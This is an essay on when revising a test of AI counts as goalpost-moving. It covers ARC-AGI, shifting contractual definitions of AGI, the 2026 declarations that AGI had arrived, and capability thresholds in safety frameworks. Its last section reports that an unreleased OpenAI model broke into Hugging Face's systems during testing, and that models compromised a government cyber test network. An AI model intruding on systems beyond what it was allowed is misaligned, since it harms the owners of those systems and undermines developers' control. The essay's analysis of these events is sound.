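People who ask for a harder test after a machine has passed the old one are often accused of moving the goalposts. Goalpost-moving means changing what counts as success or failure after learning the result, in order to protect a conclusion. A sceptic who said beforehand that a test was only a first step isn't moving the goalposts by asking for a harder one, and neither is someone who changes a test in a way that makes their own view harder to defend.

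Several honest reactions look much like moving the goalposts. Sometimes a result shows that a test never measured what people had hoped, as Hofstadter found with chess. Designers also replace tests that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best systems, which doesn't deny that those systems passed the old tests. A group of critics can also seem to change its demands when no member has. If one critic thinks AGI must hold a conversation and another thinks it must hold down a job, the first will stop objecting when good chatbots arrive and the second will continue. Anyone who treats them as a single group will think the group changed its demand.

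Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to a region with vague borders, which matter only once you are close. People a thousand miles from the Alps can agree on which way to travel without agreeing on where the Alps begin. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on when it is fair to revise a test of AI, quotes a similar remark by Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy. She thinks today's best systems have "surpassed some people's definitions of AGI, while falling well short of others'". Someone who never needed a precise definition of AGI isn't moving a goalpost by giving one for the first time. But they already know what AI can do, so they can easily choose a definition that current systems just meet or just miss.

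### Neptune and the epicycles

The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a line of research progressive if its revisions predict something new and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its revisions only account for past failures. The astronomers who proposed Neptune said where to look for it, so they could have been wrong, and Johann Galle found it there. *Summits and Goalposts* contrasts them with the followers of Ptolemy, who believed that the planets circle the Earth. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, they added epicycles, small extra circles in its orbit. The epicycles fitted the movements astronomers had already recorded but didn't lead them to anything new.

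The same reasoning applies to Vulcan, the planet that astronomers wrongly proposed to explain Mercury's orbit. The proposal was reasonable because it also gave them somewhere to look. If they had kept inventing reasons why nobody could see the planet, it would have become an ad hoc fix, like an epicycle. It can therefore take years to tell whether a revision is a correction or a moved goalpost, and Lakatos accepted that a degenerating line of research might recover.

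The definition of goalpost-moving and Lakatos's distinction suggest four questions to ask about any change to a test:

1. Did the reviser announce the change before the result?
2. Does the new rule apply to both sides, for example to people as well as machines?
3. Does the change make a new prediction that could fail?
4. Does the reviser admit what the old result showed? If failing the old test counted against a machine, passing it has to count in the machine's favour.

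A "no" to the first question doesn't rule out a legitimate correction, because some flaws become apparent only when a machine passes the test. But it makes the answers to the other questions more important.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests have a long enough written record to apply these questions to. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By this definition, a program that becomes excellent at Go after millions of games may not be very intelligent. His test therefore used puzzles that were all different. Since 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, has run the tests and produced two more versions.

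| Version | Launched | What the test-taker does | Notable AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid | 75.7% and 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, but with several steps or interacting rules (people need about 5 minutes per task instead of 30 seconds) | 37.6% and 54% in late 2025, and close to human level about a year after launch |
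| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Plays unfamiliar games without instructions, and has to discover the goal as well as the rules | Under 1% at launch, 62.7% and 99.9% in September 2026 |

In 2019 Chollet thought a program that could solve the first version of the test as well as people do could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally take human-level reasoning. He called this "highly speculative" and compared it to earlier hopes for chess programs. He wrote that it might prove wrong if the puzzles turned out to have unintelligent shortcuts. He also listed the test's weaknesses, including that the test-taker couldn't interact with the puzzle and learn from feedback.

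OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI in December 2024 within the test's $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough" but wrote that o3 was not AGI, and that he had said "dozens of times this year" that the test could not prove AGI. *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (March 2024) had already argued that a program able to solve the puzzles might still lack human-level problem-solving. The caveat therefore predated o3, although Chollet was claiming less for the test than he had in 2019.

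He also made a falsifiable prediction that o3 would score under 30% on version 2, which had been in preparation since 2022, and that a smart person would score over 95% without training. The prediction about o3 looks sound, since *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, a model released almost a year after o3's result. The prediction about people is doubtful. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the official human score of 100% means only that at least two people solved each task at least in part. Its author knew of nobody who had solved all 120 tasks in the set used to rank AI systems.

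Chollet's worry about shortcuts proved justified. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the puzzles were presented as grids of numbers. The model's reasoning referred to the right colour for each number, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. This is a good reason to change the test, although it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from having seen that material. The foundation deliberately made the private games in version 3 unlike the public ones.

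The change to games also wasn't a response to high scores on version 2. Chollet had suggested testing AI on unfamiliar games in 2019, and the foundation released a preview of version 3 in July 2025, when AI systems were still doing badly on version 2. Before version 3 launched, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described the new format and the abilities it would require.

A low score at launch, however, is not much of a successful prediction. The foundation designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so current models should be expected to do badly. *Summits and Goalposts* regards the series as progressive because each version specifies new abilities to look for. That is true, but the riskier predictions are about how long the test will last and what kind of system will beat it. Lukas Donkers, who designed games for version 3, predicted in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached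 AGI* that only "a completely new paradigm" would beat it, and that a big laboratory wouldn't do so with money and computing power. Astra, from OpenAI, one of the biggest laboratories, came within months. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about Astra for outsiders to check the rest of his forecast.

### Scoring people and machines by the same rule

On version 3, the foundation scores a model on each level by dividing the number of moves a person needs by the number the model needs, then squaring the result. If a person needs 10 moves, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%.

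ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the first results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that at least two people finished each game, while the 0.26% is an efficiency score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one public game that only 2 of 14 players finished. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A commenter, momom2, accused the foundation of choosing its measure to guarantee high human scores. The gap was still enormous, but the headline made it look about twice as large as it was for an average player.

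The foundation changed its scoring on April 14, 2026 (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). It had compared each model with the second-best human player on each level, and it switched to the median player among those who finished. It explained that one lucky run could distort the old comparison. The change raised scores for both people and AI by about half a percentage point. No leading model had reached even 1%, so no one's conclusion depended on the change. The new scoring made the test slightly easier for the models that the foundation was telling the public were not AGI.

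### Astra's two scores

On September 3, 2026, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on games that OpenAI had not seen. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and controls what it can remember. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and kept only the notes Astra wrote. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

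Both numbers are real, since the same testers obtained them from the same model on the same games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that each is the best of six runs with different amounts of reasoning. At the setting that produced the 62.7%, Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter, and at the setting that produced the 99.9%, it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness. The lower score measures how well Astra plays when it has to manage its memory through written notes, and the higher one measures how well it plays with the memory features OpenAI built for it.

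There is a case for preferring either. The foundation said in its April paper that its official leaderboard would use no harness, because a true AGI shouldn't need outside help with a new task. It still says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. But human players don't forget their reasoning after every move, and Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, told Push to Talk in the spring that he would accept anything a company built into its publicly available service, provided it wasn't aimed at ARC.

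OpenAI took up this point on July 29, five weeks before Astra, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. With the reasoning preserved and long histories condensed, the model scored 38.3%. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejected any harness "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

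The principle that allows the 99.9% score to count predates that score, although a company with an obvious interest had pressed for the principle. The foundation did not announce that it would publish both kinds of score until it published Astra's. It labels them clearly, so readers can still apply whichever standard they held before.

Problems arise when people choose a score after seeing both. Suppose two people had bet on whether an AI would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 and hadn't specified a harness. Each could now claim to have won and cite the foundation as proof. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the score to the harness. But Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same memory features, so the harness can't explain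 most of the 99.9%. The comparison is rough because Sol played the public games. According to the foundation's paper, these are easier than the private games, but according to its current testing policy, they are harder than the set Astra played. With the official harness, Astra scored eight times Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games.

### What the foundation conceded

Before the launch, ARC Prize wrote on its *ARC-AGI-3* web page that AGI would have arrived once someone built a machine that learns as efficiently as people do. With the adapter, Astra took fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation can fairly answer that it defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, and that these games cover only a few skills. Donkers had also said in the spring that beating version 3 wouldn't mean AGI. But the web page was advertising a test of learning efficiency,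 so readers could easily have taken the statement as a promise that matching people on the test would count as AGI.

Kamradt had also given a version of the argument that he called falsifiable, which is that people can do these problems and AI cannot, so we don't have AGI. If the adapter score counts, the premise is now false. This doesn't prove that Astra is AGI, but anyone who still says it isn't needs a different reason. The foundation offers one, which is that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

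It also admitted that it had wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people even when they could finish a game, and reported that Astra did not need many more. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. A user of the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* had predicted that he would instead accuse the companies of gaming the test and release a fourth version. Chollet could have made that accusation, since he had expected companies to beat version 3 by guessing possible tasks in advance and training on them.

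The foundation is now working on new tests. It calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target", which could mean that the tests never end. Chollet gave a stopping point in 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This point would be easier to check if the foundation said how long its designers must try and fail to create such tasks. The foundation should also keep the words "ordinary people", because it is considering a test of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds better versions of itself, and most people couldn't build an AI at all.

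### Raising the bar and lowering it

Leaving out the definition when announcing AGI lowers the standard without anyone having to say so. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced AGI in September 2026 without giving a definition or a test, although OpenAI's charter had long defined AGI by economically valuable work. According to the AGI Society, Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

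Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts the other way. Marcus had helped write one definition of AGI, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, several of which Forrester thinks would take superintelligence. Marcus didn't invent the tasks in response to Astra, since he had published them well before it. Still, someone who has endorsed two standards can appeal to the harder one after a strong result, just as someone can choose between Astra's two scores.

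Marcus did better on the day of Astra's release. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called Astra's ARC result "great and impressive" but not proof of AGI, and said he suspected the model would have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He credited the result and made a new prediction, though he would need to say how many problems count as "loads" to make it testable.

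## Changing definitions of AGI in companies and contracts

Brockman could have applied OpenAI's own definition of AGI to Astra. The company's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, stood to lose valuable rights if OpenAI built such a system. The two companies therefore had an unusually strong reason to agree on what AGI meant. They changed the terms of their agreement at least three times, and the last change removed AGI from those terms.

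### The AGI clause

The charter's definition is hard to apply. "Most" could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of what employers spend on wages. The charter doesn't specify which, or who decides whether a system meets the definition.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) said it would pay for its research by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

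Brockman also wrote the announcement, and he described AGI differently from the charter. He said AGI would be able to master a field "to the world-expert level" and would master more fields than any one human. An AI that did most office jobs slightly better than the people in them might satisfy the charter without being a world expert in anything. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract repeats the charter's wording almost exactly. The contract became public only as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

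OpenAI's website said that the board of its nonprofit would decide when the company had reached AGI. A clause excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, so the board would have benefited its own company by declaring that it had reached AGI. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* cites a New York Times report that the clause also had a non-financial purpose and was meant to stop Microsoft from misusing AGI.

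In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft added a financial test, which the news site The Information revealed in December 2024. According to that report, quoted in Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" about $100 billion, the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the charter's definition.

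A definition based on profit was easier to judge than "most economically valuable work" because an accountant can check a profit. But the definition referred to the ability to generate a profit rather than a profit already made, so somebody would still have had to forecast future sales. heise online left out this distinction and reported that a model would count as AGI once it generated $100 billion.

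Profit is also poor evidence of general intelligence. Apple and Alphabet have each made far more than $100 billion in total without AGI, and a company that built AGI might make very little if competitors soon matched it or it gave the system away. The figure makes more sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay it everything it was owed. OpenAI was losing about $5 billion a year at the time and expected no annual profit before 2029, so the test also postponed any argument about AGI for years.

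### From a panel to a calendar

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced the next version, under which any declaration of AGI by the company "will now be verified by an independent expert panel". The announcement did not name the panel's members or explain how they would decide.

If the panel had confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. For example, if OpenAI had annual revenue of $50 billion and owed Microsoft a fifth of it, OpenAI would have saved $10 billion a year. Microsoft had less to lose than before, because it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI. It also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have recovered some of its losses as a shareholder.

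The panel removed the worst conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer judge its own claim. But the panel could act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI and preferred not to announce it, nobody else could have asked the panel to rule.

The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with contracts that have clearer triggers. Some catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters, now depend on the wind speed at a particular place instead of a government's declaration of an emergency. When one drug company buys another, part of the price may depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date. Like the drug regulator, the AGI panel would have been an outside body with the power to decide. But drug companies know in advance what trials the regulator expects,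 and no one had published an equivalent for AGI.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". They didn't repeat the definition, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the profit test still applied.

Two months later, on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which it will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Verge agreed.

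The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the renegotiation began because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI won the right to do so, while Microsoft secured payments that a declaration of AGI could not cut short and stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models. The payments to Microsoft now depend on a fixed end date and a cap on the total, rather than on a panel of experts deciding whether AGI has been reached.

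These changes weren't goalpost-moving in the usual sense, because both sides agreed to each one and neither was trying to escape a result that had already occurred. But between 2023 and December 2024, members of the public who relied on the charter to work out when Microsoft would lose its rights would have been using the wrong test.

### The September declarations

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, a little over four months after the clause ended. At a briefing for reporters, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

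Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, with billions of dollars at stake. In September 2026, it would have had no such effect, and nobody was responsible for checking it. Siegler concluded that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. That may be unfair, since Brockman may simply have been impressed by the model. But even a sincere claim is weak evidence when the speaker risks nothing by making it and no one can overrule it.

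Reporters disagreed about what Brockman had claimed. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, wrote that people could eventually see Astra as the arrival of AGI, and that Brockman left users to decide whether it qualified. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, was much firmer. In an interview recorded before the launch and summarised by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Brockman said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This is a reasonable claim about a gradual change with no agreed boundary, but a poor showing by Astra would not have proved it wrong.

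Brockman came closest to giving a criterion when he linked the AGI era to AI that can operate a computer as a person does, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers can test this ability, and Astra scored 72.6% on one such test, OSWorld 2.0. But Brockman did not say what score would qualify, and Anthropic had already offered an early version of the same ability in 2024.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang followed within days, declaring that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that Huang had already announced AGI once in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents. If that earlier announcement was correct, Astra did not bring about AGI.

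People who aren't enthusiastic about AI can also have reasons to claim that AGI has arrived. In 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, arguing that GPT-4 was already AGI and that OpenAI had therefore broken its founding agreement, as Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports. Few people would now call GPT-4 generally intelligent by the standard in OpenAI's charter, but that standard was loose enough to allow the argument in court.

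### One model, several answers

AI researchers who responded to the September announcements disagreed mainly about definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and skill as separate dimensions (Musser, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*). A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks AGI arrived with those models because there was no fixed limit to what people could ask them to do. He and Peter Norvig had made this argument in 2023, so he did not adjust it to fit Astra.

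Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI for decades, expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to learn better from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, another veteran of the field, uses Astra and thinks it lacks a creative spark. He finds that it works faster than he does but doesn't do anything he couldn't do himself.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make the term AGI more precise by proposing levels that grade a general system by how it compares with people. An "Emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of mental tasks. A "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult, and the higher levels require it to outperform 90%, 99% and then 100% of skilled adults. The researchers rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging. With these levels, people can agree that a system has improved without agreeing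 on whether it is AGI, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and a large group of co-authors, including Gary Marcus, proposed measuring progress toward AGI as a percentage. They defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divided this into ten abilities worth 10 points each, such as mathematics, reasoning and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and any model with that gap can score at most 90%. The equal weights are a choice, and an employer might care far more about memory than about the speed of simple tasks.

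Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. In a 2024 essay, he described this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer like a remote worker, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. He also expected that its owners could run millions of copies. This is a more demanding standard than matching a well-educated adult.

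The table applies these definitions to Astra. Most of the scores are OpenAI's own figures, collected by the AGI Society. The verdicts are rough because nobody has run a full assessment under most of the definitions.

| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: open-ended ability through language | People can ask it to attempt almost anything they can put in words | Yes, and so were the models of 2023 |
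| DeepMind's "Emerging" level | Well ahead of the ChatGPT that earned this rating | Yes |
| DeepMind's "Competent" level | Beats the median player on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, but many other skills are untested | Possibly |
| Brockman in 2019: world expert in more fields than any human | 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and record scores on some biology, chemistry, medicine and physics tests | Possibly |
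| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most valuable work | 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not shown |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Strong in mathematics and science, with less evidence about long projects | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and co-authors: 100% on ten abilities | Depends on whether it can store lasting memories, which GPT-5 could not | Probably not |
| Bach: learns better than people from less | OpenAI's largest training run so far | No |
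| The $100 billion profit test | OpenAI has not earned anything like this | No |

The charter's row matters most, because OpenAI chose that definition itself. The percentages alone don't show whether Astra does better than the people paid for such work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that OpenAI released Astra without a result on one of its own benchmarks of economic work. A good score on it would have been some of the most relevant evidence Brockman could have offered.

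*Our vision for the future of AGI*, on OpenAI's website, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Unlike the charter's definition, this one doesn't mention work or autonomy. A model that outperforms most people in exams but can't do a job unsupervised might meet this definition but not the charter's.

### Forecasts that ask different questions

Two forecasts of "AGI" can disagree because the forecasters expect different things or because they are answering different questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two popular questions whose forecasts journalists often quote as dates for AGI. One is when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly announced, and the other is when the first "general" system will be. Each question requires a single system to pass four tests.

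| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-only Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver award | A two-hour Turing test that can include images and sound |
| Knowledge or reasoning | At least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas | At least 90% on average across a wide range of exam subjects, and 75% in each |
| Technical skill | A score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | At least 90% on a set of interview-level programming problems |
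| Physical skill or play | Explores every room of the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a complicated model car from its instructions |

A language model with no body could pass everything in the first column and still fail the second, because it couldn't build the car. Someone who expects fast progress in software and slow progress in robotics should therefore give a very different date for each. A reader who sees only headlines about when forecasters expect AGI could mistake the difference for a change of mind.

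The first question also shows how a precise rule can become outdated. The organisers last held the Loebner Prize in 2019, so someone has to judge what would have won it. The rule also requires that the system saw fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which made sense when researchers trained models on selected data. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more. It could get every mathematics problem right and still not qualify because of its training data.

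Forecasts of AGI depend on how the question is worded, even within a single survey. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Someone could accurately cite the first date to argue that researchers expect AGI soon, or the second to argue that they don't.

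The history of the Microsoft contract also shows that the answer to a forecast question can depend on who judges whether AGI has been achieved. If two people had bet in January 2026 on whether OpenAI would "achieve AGI" by the end of the year, and had relied on public statements by OpenAI's leaders, Brockman's remarks would probably have settled the bet as a yes. If they had relied on the expert panel, the bet could not have been settled as a yes after April, whatever Astra could do.

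### Whether to drop the word

Some researchers would prefer to stop using the term "AGI". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that a shared word creates an "illusion of consensus" among people who want different things. It also argues that a vague goal leads to bad science, because researchers can present almost any result afterwards as progress towards AGI.

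Much of the difficulty in defining AGI comes from the word "general". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers mean by it, including the variety of tasks a system can do, its ability to handle unfamiliar data, and whether its performance surprises people. They also criticise OpenAI's charter for reducing scientific and social questions to economic value. They would replace the single goal of AGI with several specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

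Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that disagreements about what terms like privacy and fairness mean can be useful when everyone is open about them. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That would be at least as hard to test as AGI, so the case for their proposal depends on its specific goals.

The best argument for keeping the term "AGI" is that a vague term can still point in a real direction, as in Geoffrey Irving's comparison with the Alps. Most of the definitions in the table would put Astra ahead of GPT-4, so people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can often agree that it is closer. The term also gave the few researchers who wanted to build thinking machines a shared name for their goal. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building such machines seemed like "a nutcase".

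But they don't always agree even on that. If intelligence means learning a lot from a little, as Bach thinks, a model that needed OpenAI's largest training run may be no closer to AGI than its predecessors. Bach and Brockman disagree about which direction leads to AGI, rather than how far away it is, and their use of the same word hides this.

OpenAI has already begun to rely less on the term "AGI". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles in which Altman gives AGI less prominence than the charter did and focuses more on present concerns. Dropping the term would not by itself make a company's claims less vague or easier to test, since "superintelligence" and "the AGI era" are no clearer.

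It seems reasonable to use "AGI" when discussing the field's general direction, but not where something depends on whether AGI has arrived. Companies can write a date or a sum of money into a contract instead, as Microsoft and OpenAI eventually did. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will replace office workers can ask what share of particular tasks companies have handed over to it, and ask about robots separately.

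## Danger thresholds in company safety policies

The largest AI developers also use specific abilities instead of the word "AGI" in their safety policies. Each policy describes a dangerous ability, commits the company to checking for it, and promises safeguards if a model has it. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which announced the policy's third version, calls these "if-then" commitments. If a model reaches one of these thresholds, the company has to pay for safeguards or delay a product, so it has a reason not to say so. A company that declares AGI, by contrast, usually has something to gain.

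### How precise the thresholds are

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one of the most precise thresholds, for AI that automates AI research. A model meets this threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if effective scale, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, normally grew ninefold in a year, doubled speed would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. A 40-fold gain would fall short because it equals about 1.7 years of normal progress.

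Even with these figures, people can disagree about whether a model meets the threshold. The normal rate is the rate without significant help from AI, which becomes harder to estimate as AI contributes more. Anthropic itself decides whether its models meet the threshold, and it says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will determine this.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected real-world systems without human help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Researchers can test for both abilities, although the framework sets no number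 for "many". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

Google DeepMind's thresholds are the vaguest of the three. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the first level for biological and similar weapons if it helped people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and nobody has good figures for either. Two careful assessors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model had reached the level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the current version, concludes that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

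### Thresholds that fired

Biological thresholds were the first to be triggered. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections (ASL-3) because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) allowed it to deploy a model past the threshold only with those protections. OpenAI warned in June that its models were approaching its biological threshold, and in July it rated ChatGPT Agent High, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) recounts. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level set below its threshold for biological or chemical weapons.

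A company that acts when it cannot rule out a danger will have more false alarms and fewer misses. This is sensible when a miss could kill many people. But a model can then cross a threshold because the company's tests are no longer hard enough to rule out the danger, so crossing it is weaker evidence that the danger is real.

OpenAI's models next approached its cyber thresholds. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and a successor scored 76% three months later. According to Axios, OpenAI said in December that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before.

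Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development as well. The need for safeguards during development had become clear when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal testing. On August 18, OpenAI announced tighter controls on its research systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the warning. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November and rated that model Critical as well.

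A sceptic could suspect that companies call their models "too dangerous" partly as advertising. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no model to sell, provided outside evidence on December 1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives median costs of $168 and $429 for a successful run and reports that AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

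An OpenAI model reached a threshold, OpenAI acknowledged it, and AISI later agreed. AISI's evidence is limited because the test network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results are evidence about what the models can do, but not about whether OpenAI's promised response works. Because OpenAI had already announced the rating, the episode doesn't show what would happen if a company denied that one of its models had reached a threshold.

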